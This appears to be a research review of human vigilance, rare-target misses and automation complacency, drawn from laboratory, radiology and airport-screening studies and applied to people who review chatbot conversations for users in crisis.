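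Watchers may instead adopt stricter cut-offs because they learn how rare signals are. Craig (1978) examined 30 published studies and argued that watchers expect too many signals at first and say yes less often as they learn. If so, part of the decrement comes from newcomers adjusting to the signal rate. Experienced reviewers might show a smaller decrement during a shift because they were already strict when it began.

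The table extends each explanation to someone reading conversations, which none of these theories was built to describe.

| Explanation | What a reviewer would do late in a shift |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Read every line, but confuse veiled danger with ordinary complaint more often |
| Mind-wandering | Pass over whole messages, including explicit ones, and catch them on a second reading |
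| Failing control of attention | Drift more often and for longer, mostly in dull chats, until something gripping appears |
| Learned expectations | Notice worrying messages, but want more evidence before escalating |

A company could test some of these predictions. If late misses include explicit messages as often as veiled ones, and the same reviewers catch the missed messages on a second reading, mind-wandering is the better explanation. *The vigilance decrement* suggests that no single explanation will be enough, because several causes can operate at once and their importance can vary between tasks.

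### Watching numbers instead of lights

Experiments with symbols have produced inconsistent results. Warm and colleagues (1984) showed people pairs of digits and found that detection fell over time when the rule for spotting a signal was simple, but rose when the rule was more complicated. Other researchers could not reproduce the rise.

In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley designed a task whose difficulty lay in judgment rather than eyesight. Participants imagined they were monitoring a computer network for malicious activity. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers, which averaged 490 in normal traffic and 510 in an attack, with a good deal of overlap. Someone who used only one of the four numbers could reach a sensitivity (d′) of at most 1, compared with 2 for someone who averaged all four,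 so skimming hurt detection, as it does in a long transcript.

Of 200 people recruited online, 180 performed well enough to be included in the analysis. Over 12 minutes their hit rate fell by about one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no change. The share of trials on which they weren't paying attention rose from about 5% to 7%, but they also became slightly better at estimating the averages, which partly offset the lapses in attention. They didn't become stricter, perhaps because the instructions had told them 500 was the dividing line.

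This is mildly encouraging for people who read text, but the signals were not rare, since one display in five was an attack. Gyles and colleagues point to an experiment with digits by Claypoole and colleagues (2019), in which at most 2% of items were signals and the hit rate dropped by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. The tasks differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole contrast, but the study with the small decline is also less like crisis review.

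### Misses that begin with the first hour

Prevalence experiments usually let people look for as long as they want. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with vigilance research, where the signals are brief, and notes that medical and security screeners examine complex images that stay up until they move on. A transcript also stays available until the reviewer moves on, so this research transfers to crisis review more easily than the clock test does.

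In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. As tools became rarer, people also became quicker to answer that nothing was there, often giving up before they could have found a typical target.

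Some of this rise in misses is optimal under signal detection theory. An ideal watcher with a d′ of 3, who weighs both kinds of error equally, would also miss 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, but about half of them at 1%. The miss rate of the people in the experiment also rose, but by less.

Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were mistakes in pressing the key rather than in seeing the target. After hundreds of empty displays, people get into a rhythm of pressing "absent" and sometimes press it just as they notice the target. Participants who were allowed to correct their previous answer caught many of their own mistakes. If this explanation is right, rare targets are not especially hard to find, and an undo button would solve much of the problem.

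Wolfe and his colleagues responded in 2007 with harder images, simulated X-rays of luggage, and people still missed far more targets when targets were rare. Rarity changed their criterion (how readily they reported a target), not d′ (how well they could tell targets from non-targets). In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct their answers in a similar search, and many of the misses remained. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) still describes the effect as stubborn.

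Both sides may be right about different tasks. Being able to correct a response helps people who noticed the target but pressed the wrong key, but it can't help those who stopped looking too soon or judged the target harmless. For example, being able to reopen a chat would help a reviewer who reflexively clicked "dismiss" and saw the word "tonight" as the page closed, but not one who never scrolled down to that message.

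Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and examined how often the participants' minds wandered. If mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets, the prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement share a cause, although the prevalence effect can appear without a long watch. Even the 10% targets were far more common than crisis signals in unfiltered conversations.

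*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examines lower rates, using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Of 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The gap is very large, though the players were not professionals and some rare items may have been harder to recognise for other reasons.

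These rates are for each kind of item, and players could do well overall while missing nearly all of one kind. The same could happen in a review queue. If 7% of its conversations are real crises and nearly all of those involve suicidal thoughts, reviewers might become good at spotting suicidal thoughts and have a high overall hit rate, but still miss the rare user who is manic or planning to attack a colleague.

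### Rare attacks in an inbox

In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated office work with 300 e-mails and catch the cyberattacks among them. Many of the e-mails involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, depending on the group. They were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer.

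They called this the "prevalence paradox" because better filters make attacks rarer, and people then become worse at catching the ones that get through. The same could happen if a chatbot company improves its software and then relies on people to read the conversations the software didn't flag. It would not happen in a queue of flagged conversations if the improved software removed harmless ones, because crises would then make up a larger share of what reviewers see.

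The experiment supports the idea that the prevalence effect extends to reading, but it is weak evidence of the effect's size. At a rate of 1%, each person saw three attacks, so one miss lowered that person's score by 33 percentage points. Attackers also design e-mails to look ordinary, while a distressed person may ask for help openly. And because the participants had office work to do, they were more like people who come across a crisis while reading chats to improve a chatbot than reviewers whose only job is to look for one.

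### When the category widens

In the experiments described so far, rarity made people say yes too seldom, but *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) found that it can also make them say yes too often.

In one study, researchers showed people hundreds of dots, one at a time, ranging from very blue to very purple, and asked whether each was blue. For some people, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6% partway through. As blue dots became rare, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them about the change, told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

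People also began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare. In another experiment, people read proposals for scientific studies and judged whether they were ethical. When unethical proposals became rare, people rejected innocuous ones that would have passed earlier. This task is closer to crisis review than the dots or even the e-mails, in that people had to read and make a judgment about harm.

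When targets became rare, Wolfe's searchers needed more evidence before reporting one, and Levari's judges needed less. In signal detection terms, the searchers raised their criterion and the judges lowered theirs. The difference is partly due to the tasks. Wolfe's searchers had to find a definite object hidden among others, and those who expected to find nothing stopped looking. Levari's dots were in plain view, and the judges only had to decide whether each one was blue. They seem to have done this by comparing it with the dots they had seen recently.

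In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues showed that feedback also affects how people judge rare targets. They used the blue and purple dots and varied whether people learned after each answer if it was right. As targets grew rare, people became stricter with feedback, as in Wolfe's searches, and more lenient without it, as in Levari's experiments.

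Reviewers often don't learn what happened to the people whose chats they read, so their job is more like the version without feedback. If the result carries over, reviewers who see few real crises may gradually come to treat ordinary sadness as one. But they also have to find the worrying message, and Wolfe's result applies to that search. The same reviewer could miss an explicit plan in a long conversation and then escalate a student's complaint about exams.

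A manager might not notice either error from the number of escalations. If crises halve and reviewers widen their definition at the same time, escalations could stay level while the share that are real falls. To find out, someone would have to give reviewers old conversations with agreed answers and see whether their judgments have changed.

### What short laboratory tasks cannot show

None of these experiments used transcripts of people talking to chatbots. Participants watched for only minutes or hours, so the results can't show how a year of the work affects reviewers. Practice might make reviewers faster and more accurate, or they might grow numb to distressing messages. Missing a double step on a clock also harms nobody, whereas reviewers who know that a miss could lead to a death may try harder than volunteers do, or escalate more readily to protect themselves.

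Experimenters also face a trade-off between realism and measurement, because they need a fair number of false alarms to calculate d′ properly and watchers in realistic tasks make very few. The cognitive scientist Don Norman suggested to the vigilance researcher Harry Jerison that experimenters should change the task to induce more, but Jerison thought this might remove the features that made it a good test of sustained attention. Gyles and colleagues' network task illustrates the trade-off. Its false alarm rate of about 30% provided enough errors to fit their model, but a reviewer who escalated 30% of harmless chats would soon overwhelm the people handling the escalations.

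Very rare signals also take a long time to study. At a prevalence of 0.1% and two minutes per conversation, a person would need about 667 hours of reading to encounter 20 crises. If that person caught 15 of them, the measured hit rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of roughly 19 percentage points.

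## Experiments on people checking an automated system

Before opening a conversation, a reviewer who works with a classifier already has some evidence about whether it contains a crisis, because the classifier has either flagged it or not. This can save a lot of effort, but it may also lead reviewers to look less carefully than they would alone.

The effect could depend on whether the reviewer is judging a conversation that the classifier has flagged or has to notice danger in one without a flag. Reviewers face the second task when an auditor reads a random sample, or when a clinic's staff read every message with a classifier running in the background.

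Most experiments on people checking automated systems used flight simulators, and a few recent ones used text or code from language models. No participant read a conversation with a person in danger, so applying the results to reviewers of AI conversations is an inference.

### Failures that people stopped looking for

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

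In one experiment, people watched for malfunctions that an automated routine missed. For some people, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures. They caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose routine kept changing. This was the first experimental evidence of automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works.

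Some of the people with a constant routine had one that performed consistently poorly, so steady performance may be enough to make people check less, even when it isn't good. A classifier that works much the same way for months could have this effect on reviewers. Deliberately varying its quality would be a strange remedy, though, and Bainbridge had already warned against it.

The difference disappeared when participants only had to watch for malfunctions, and they noticed failures very efficiently whichever routine they had. This is encouraging for reviewers who only read conversations, but less so for a school counsellor who gets alerts between appointments or an auditor who also has to score each conversation for tone and accuracy. Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, so participants regularly practised catching its failures, whereas an auditor might read thousands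 of unflagged conversations before finding a crisis that the classifier missed.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because an automated aid gave no warning. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew eight short flights on a simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

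There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

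Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated this as a serious warning about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid was wrong. The aid would have done more harm than good only if those 12 events had mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as the others.

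Something similar could happen in crisis review if the crises a classifier misses are the most dangerous ones. This is possible, since a person with a settled plan may say little about it. The harm would not show up in an average over all conversations.

The students guessed on average that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain these errors. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. Telling reviewers that a classifier is imperfect may therefore do little if they still think finding crises is the classifier's job.

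In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Omission errors were about as common whether the students had a partner, saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, or were told to check every instruction. A briefing on the two kinds of error didn't reduce omissions either, but it did reduce commission errors, from 3.8 out of six after ordinary training to 2.6.

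This suggests that briefing reviewers could help them question a doubtful flag but might not help them find a crisis the classifier missed. The test of working in pairs was also rather weak, because the second student had 75 multiplication problems to do at the same time.

### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on attention. In their model, how inclined people are to rely on a system depends on the person, how reliable the system seems, and how much other work there is. People who rely on the system shift some of their attention from the raw information, such as the gauges, to other things.

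While an automated system works, people who check it less closely lose nothing and get more of their other work done. The habit therefore grows stronger with each uneventful hour, though it weakens when they notice a failure. When the system does fail, they may not look at the information that would have revealed the failure, or they may look at it without taking it in.

Reviewers can also look at a transcript without taking it in. Someone who has seen the label "probable fiction" can scroll through the whole conversation and absorb nothing beyond the label. Nobody could detect this from a log showing that the reviewer opened the conversation and spent two minutes on it.

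Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice could not overcome it. More practice with a system that usually works may strengthen the habit. They also wrote that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That fits Skitka's results if "prevent" means eliminate, since the students who had the briefing still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. But the briefing reduced that rate by a third, which is a worthwhile improvement. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had people experience the aid failing during training, and these people later checked its advice more thoroughly.

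In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product look trustworthy, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

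These radiologists judged images in front of them, much as a reviewer judges a flagged conversation that comes with a risk score. If the result carries over, a wrong score of "low" could lead even a very experienced reviewer to dismiss a real crisis. This would be a commission error because the reviewer followed the classifier's wrong advice, even though the outcome is a missed crisis.

### Following a flag and trusting silence

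Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), named two ways of following a warning system. Compliance means acting when the warning comes on, and reliance means not acting because it is off. Meyer's example was a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by turning on the heating when the light comes on, and relies on the light by leaving the heating off because the light is off.

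Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that too much compliance leads to commission errors and too much reliance leads to omission errors. The table applies this to a reviewer.

| | Going along with the classifier | What goes wrong if the classifier is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversation | Compliance: treating it as a crisis | A needless escalation |
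| Unflagged conversation | Reliance: treating it as harmless | A missed crisis |

Reviewers can also comply too little, for example by dismissing every flag, or rely too little, by repeatedly rereading every unflagged conversation.

False alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this with people who steered a marker while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. Misses affected only reliance, as expected, but false alarms affected both, perhaps because they are so conspicuous that people lose confidence in the whole aid. The aid prone to false alarms also hurt overall performance more than the one prone to misses.

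In a review queue, reviewers see many false alarms every day but almost never learn of a miss. Their compliance (acting on flags) can therefore adjust to the classifier's real performance, but they have little evidence for adjusting their reliance (trusting that unflagged conversations are safe). If false alarms lower reliance, as they did in this experiment, reviewers could become more careful with unflagged conversations. But they would do so for the wrong reason, since a classifier with many false alarms has usually been set to miss fewer crises.

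Relying on the classifier can also lead reviewers to miss a crisis inside a flagged conversation. If the classifier marked one angry message as a possible threat, the reviewer may treat the other 60 messages as already cleared and could easily miss a suicidal remark among them.

Alberdi and colleagues described a second form of reliance, in which people still examine everything but become less cautious about borderline cases. A reader working alone might escalate an ambiguous conversation to be safe. With a classifier, the same reader might not escalate it, assuming that the classifier would have flagged a real crisis.

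### Does a classifier that cries wolf get ignored?

After enough false alarms, people may stop responding even to true ones, which psychologists call the cry wolf effect. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley wrote that false alarms are a common reason people neglect automated systems. They argued that designers often cause this by setting the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

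Laboratory evidence for the effect is strong when people cannot check whether an alarm is true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in 1995 that about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. A reviewer who did the same with a queue in which 8% of flags were real crises would act on about one flag in 12, more or less at random, and miss nearly all the crises.

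But a reviewer can check a flag by reading the conversation. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested the effect of being able to check alarms in four experiments with 256 people. When participants had no way to check, and at most half of the alarms were true, most of them ignored a large number of alarms. When they could look at information that showed whether an alarm was true, they ignored far fewer, even if looking took some effort. Having other work to do at the same time affected how much being able to check helped.

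Evidence from a real workplace also counts against the effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 495 alerts warning American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore the true ones. They had often dealt with the problem before the alert went off. These controllers were already watching the aircraft, so they didn't depend on alerts to notice conflicts. A reviewer who sees a conversation only because it was flagged has no such independent view. A queue in which 92% of flags are false is also a much harder test than the controllers faced.

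A sensible adjustment can also look like the cry wolf effect. A reviewer who reads each flagged conversation closely but escalates only the convincing ones may just be requiring more evidence because few flags are real, as signal detection theory recommends. The cry wolf effect would show up earlier in the review, with reviewers opening flags more slowly, skimming conversations, or dismissing them unread. A company could check its records to see whether reviewers spend less time on a flag after a long run of false ones.

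The effect can also occur within one item. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that people reading a mammogram may discount a correct prompt when several obviously false prompts surround it. Similarly, if a transcript has ten highlighted messages and nine are song lyrics or jokes, a reviewer might discount the tenth.

### How bad can an aid be before it is worse than none?

*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies. People generally did better with an aid than without one if it was right more than about 70% of the time, and tended to do worse if it was right less often. The aid's reliability mattered more when people had a lot of other work, which suggests that they relied on the aid to free their attention for that work.

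People could avoid the harm by ignoring a bad aid, but they often don't. Wickens and Colcombe noted that people depend on an aid less as it gets worse, yet may keep using it when its reliability is below about 75%, where they would do better without it. They also noted that people rely too little on good aids. When an aid is more reliable than the person, the two together do better than the person alone, but worse than if the person simply followed the aid.

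A company should not apply the 70% figure directly to a crisis classifier, because when crises are rare, the share of correct answers is almost useless for judging a classifier. If one conversation in 1,000 is a crisis, a program that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that catches 90% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations is more useful, but it is right only 99.0% of the time.

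Discriminability (d′) gives a fairer comparison. Wickens and Colcombe equated a reliability of 75% with a d′ of 1.35. The classifier in this example has a d′ of about 3.6, far above that level, even though only 8% of its flags are real. Low precision therefore doesn't mean that a classifier is too poor to help.

Comparing review with and without an automated aid is mostly theoretical for a large company, because nobody could read all its conversations. A small clinic that could read every message might do better without a weak classifier if its staff would otherwise read each one with full attention.

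### Doctors checking drafts by language models

Reviewers may also have to check a language model's writing, such as a summary of a long conversation that includes a proposed verdict. The closest evidence comes from doctors who use language models to draft replies to patients.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 primary care doctors answered simulated messages with the help of AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. Between 13 and 15 doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Only one doctor dealt with all four errors.

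The doctors had the patient's message as well as the draft, so they were in a similar position to a reviewer with a transcript and a summary. If the summary leaves out the one alarming message, the reviewer has to find it in the transcript. A study with 20 people and four errors is too small to give a precise miss rate, and doctors may take more care when a real patient is waiting for the answer.

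Doctors in real clinics seem to treat these drafts with some caution. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that few clinicians in live pilots adopted the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. But a doctor can edit a reply to make it shorter and warmer and still leave a wrong dose in it.

Careful checking also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The researchers concluded that correcting an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply. If the same is true of conversation summaries, a reviewer who checks each one properly could lose all the time the summary was supposed to save. Reviewers with a quota would then have a strong reason to skim.

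Fluent writing may make the problem worse, because a confident summary can look better supported than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Programmers who checked the wrong thing

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people use an AI agent to write short programs. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent defect that the check missed in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

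Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of the code beyond the compulsory test, but often their checks could not have revealed the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's bill. To discover this, a participant had to try a charge with an equal refund and see that the balance wasn't zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not show the problem.

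Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. Parasuraman and Manzey described a similar failure, in which people look at information without taking it in.

Like a program with a silent defect, an unflagged conversation with a crisis in it has passed the automatic check and looks fine. To find the crisis, a reviewer may need to ask a specific question, such as whether the person has mentioned pills before or why they are giving away their dog. Telling reviewers to "double-check" might only make them read more in the same way. Knowing the subject may also help. Participants who were better at Python fixed more silent defects, while those with more experience of AI agents did not. Similarly, experience in recognising suicide risk may help a reviewer more than familiarity with the classifier.

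Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether an obvious failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to restore their trust.

However, the evidence for this is weak. The group with a correct task in between had only six people, and the silent defects varied greatly in difficulty. That group's success rate was 9%, much lower than the 39% among people who had not yet seen an obvious failure. Fading alertness alone should have returned the group to about 39%, so something else, probably chance or harder tasks, must explain part of the drop.

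If the effect is real, its implications for reviewers depend on the task. Someone working through a queue constantly sees false flags, which are obvious failures, but learns from them to doubt flags. News of a crisis that the classifier missed would make a reviewer search unflagged conversations more carefully. Such news is rare, though, and the reviewer might read a harmless conversation minutes later.

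Feedback may have had a longer-lasting effect. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second half, but they recognised the defect more often when they did check. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

### When trusting the classifier is reasonable

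Many researchers dislike the word "complacency" because it blames the operator. Moray (2003) argued that the fault often lies in the automated system. Wickens and Dixon suggested that people may knowingly choose to depend on an imperfect aid to save their attention for other work. On this view, someone who misses a failure was complacent only if they checked less often than was sensible, given how rarely the system failed and what else they had to do.

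The argument is strong for unflagged conversations. With the classifier that catches 90% of crises, reviewers who spend two minutes on each conversation read for about 24 minutes per crisis in the queue. Outside the queue, only about one conversation in 9,900 is a crisis, so they would have to read for about 330 hours to come across one. Reviewers are right to spend nearly all their time on the queue, but some people in danger will go unnoticed as a result.

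The defence is much weaker for a flagged conversation that is already open, because the reviewer has the evidence on the screen and can read it in a couple of minutes. Skitka's students could also have checked the gauges at a glance, although they had to look away from the target to do so. Ignoring evidence that is so quick to check is hard to justify when a life may depend on it, unless the classifier has become better than the reviewer at judging whole conversations.

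A reviewer may also trust the classifier because they have never heard of it missing a crisis. That trust is unreasonable without checks on unflagged conversations or reports from outside, because the reviewer would have heard of no missed crises even if the classifier missed half of them.

Trusting an automated aid can shift risk from some people to others, even when the trust is well founded. Alberdi and colleagues pointed out that an aid may reduce errors on common cases but increase them on rare, difficult ones, or help the average patient while harming those of a certain age or ethnic group. A classifier might work very well on plain statements in English but poorly on teenage slang or other languages. A reviewer who trusted it equally in every case would keep misjudging people who use that slang or those languages, even if the reviewer was right on average.

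Finally, if a company employs the reviewer as an independent check on the classifier, trusting the classifier defeats the purpose. If the classifier misses 10% of crises and a person reading alone misses 20%, the company could expect only 2% to get past both, provided the reader is as likely to catch the crises the classifier missed as any others. But those crises may be harder to recognise, and a reader who knows there was no flag may look less closely. If the reader catches only half of them, 5% get past both.

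## Field studies of radiologists and airport screeners

Radiologists who screen women for breast cancer and officers who check X-rays of luggage look for rare, dangerous things every working day. They are trained for it and a miss can be fatal, so studies of them help show whether the laboratory effects also occur on the job. Neither group reads conversations, so applying the results to reviewers is still an inference.

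### Cancers hidden in ordinary work

To test whether rarity causes misses in a clinic, researchers need to know which cancers the radiologists missed. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) took mammograms (breast X-rays) from 50 women with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names, and added them to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The planted cases raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising one.

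Nine months after the last case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours. Half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and 12% in the test session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the test, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The signs were therefore visible to an expert who was expecting cancer.

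False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20%) than in the test (27%), as expected with a stricter criterion, but the difference was not statistically significant. A shift of that size also doesn't fully explain the misses. With the d′ implied by the test results, it should have raised the miss rate to about 17%, but the actual rate was 30%. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, or 50 healthy women may have been too few to measure false alarms well.

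The study's main weakness is that the two readings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out interruptions or a backlog of other work. A comparison that changed only prevalence would be very hard to run. If 10% of a clinic's patients suddenly had cancer, the radiologists would notice, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

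The 30% miss rate is also not typical of mammography. Some of the planted cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally passed as healthy, so they were probably harder to spot than average.

Other evidence from medical imaging is mixed. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence didn't affect how well radiologists could tell diseased cases from healthy ones. A later reanalysis found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed, which is consistent with prevalence affecting their criterion for calling a case diseased. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

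Newly trained airport officers did show the effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study in which Wolfe and his colleagues asked officers to look for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rays. Banned objects were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers were better at spotting them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

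This suggests that training doesn't remove the prevalence effect, though the officers were new to the job and searched test images. The carry-over could mean that finding targets makes people search better for a while. Practice could also explain part of it, since the officers had seen four sets of bags by then.

### Reading a batch in the opposite order

Workplace rules already reflect the laboratory findings about long watches. European rules limit continuous baggage screening to 20 minutes, and guidance for cervical screening in England calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that only four of the 608 earlier studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline examined it in real work.

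In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women and in the same order. If readers get worse during a batch, the women at the end have two tired readers. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested having the second reader go through the batch backwards, so that the two readers would be freshest for different women.

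For a year at each of 46 screening centres, software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch of mammograms to view it in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. The centres found cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The margin of error allows for at most one extra cancer found per 2,500 women with opposite orders.

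The two readers also disagreed about equally often in both groups. If each had been catching cancers that the other was too tired to see, they should have disagreed more when they read in opposite orders.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also examined how the first reader's decisions changed during a batch, because a remedy can fail even when the problem is real. The odds of finding a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first. The data are consistent with a fall of up to about 7%, whereas detection in the early laboratory experiments fell by at least 12% of its starting level. But 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes to read, so this analysis doesn't cover a long session.

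The recall rate, the share of women a reader wants to call back for further tests, did fall, from 6.4% for the first woman to 4.6% for the 40th. Readers raised fewer false alarms without finding noticeably fewer cancers.

### Up to 200 women without a break

Many readers go through several batches in a row. In their 2024 study, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's records to follow readers as they examined mammograms from as many as 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. At the median speed of 36 seconds per woman, that takes two hours. They also counted cancers found within three years of a clear mammogram to estimate how many the readers had missed.

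Detection did not fall significantly, but the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55 and the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The readers had become stricter about whom to recall, without a corresponding change in their ability to discriminate (d′).

English readers may have missed few additional cancers under the stricter criterion because many of the women they recall at the start of a session have only minimal signs of cancer. Becoming stricter would then mostly prevent false alarms.

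Differences between the women at the start of a batch and those at the end are unlikely to explain the pattern, because recall rates and reading times fell in the same way when readers went through a batch backwards.

The evidence that detection holds steady is weaker over 200 women than over 40. For every five additional women, the estimated odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate decline.

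Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway and found that the hit rate fell over the course of a batch. It was 88.6% for the 10th woman, 87.7% for the 60th, 85.9% for the 150th and 82.4% for the 300th. The false alarm rate also fell, from 5.4% for the 10th woman to 3.3% for the 300th.

Part of this decline may come from the order of the cases. Radiologists found cancer in 7.2 per 1,000 women in the first three positions of a batch, but in only 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th position. Backmann and colleagues suspected that coworkers had told the radiologists about worrying cases, which the radiologists then read first. The researchers excluded the first three positions from their main analysis, but less obvious sorting may have remained. They also counted a cancer as missed only if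 the other radiologist caught it, so the true hit rates were probably lower than reported.

The English and Norwegian results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Norway, radiologists found 10% fewer cancers per 1,000 readings at the 200th woman than at the 10th, while the English estimate is a fall of about 8%. A decline of that size would be slightly smaller than the mildest decline in the early laboratory studies, and would take well over an hour to appear.

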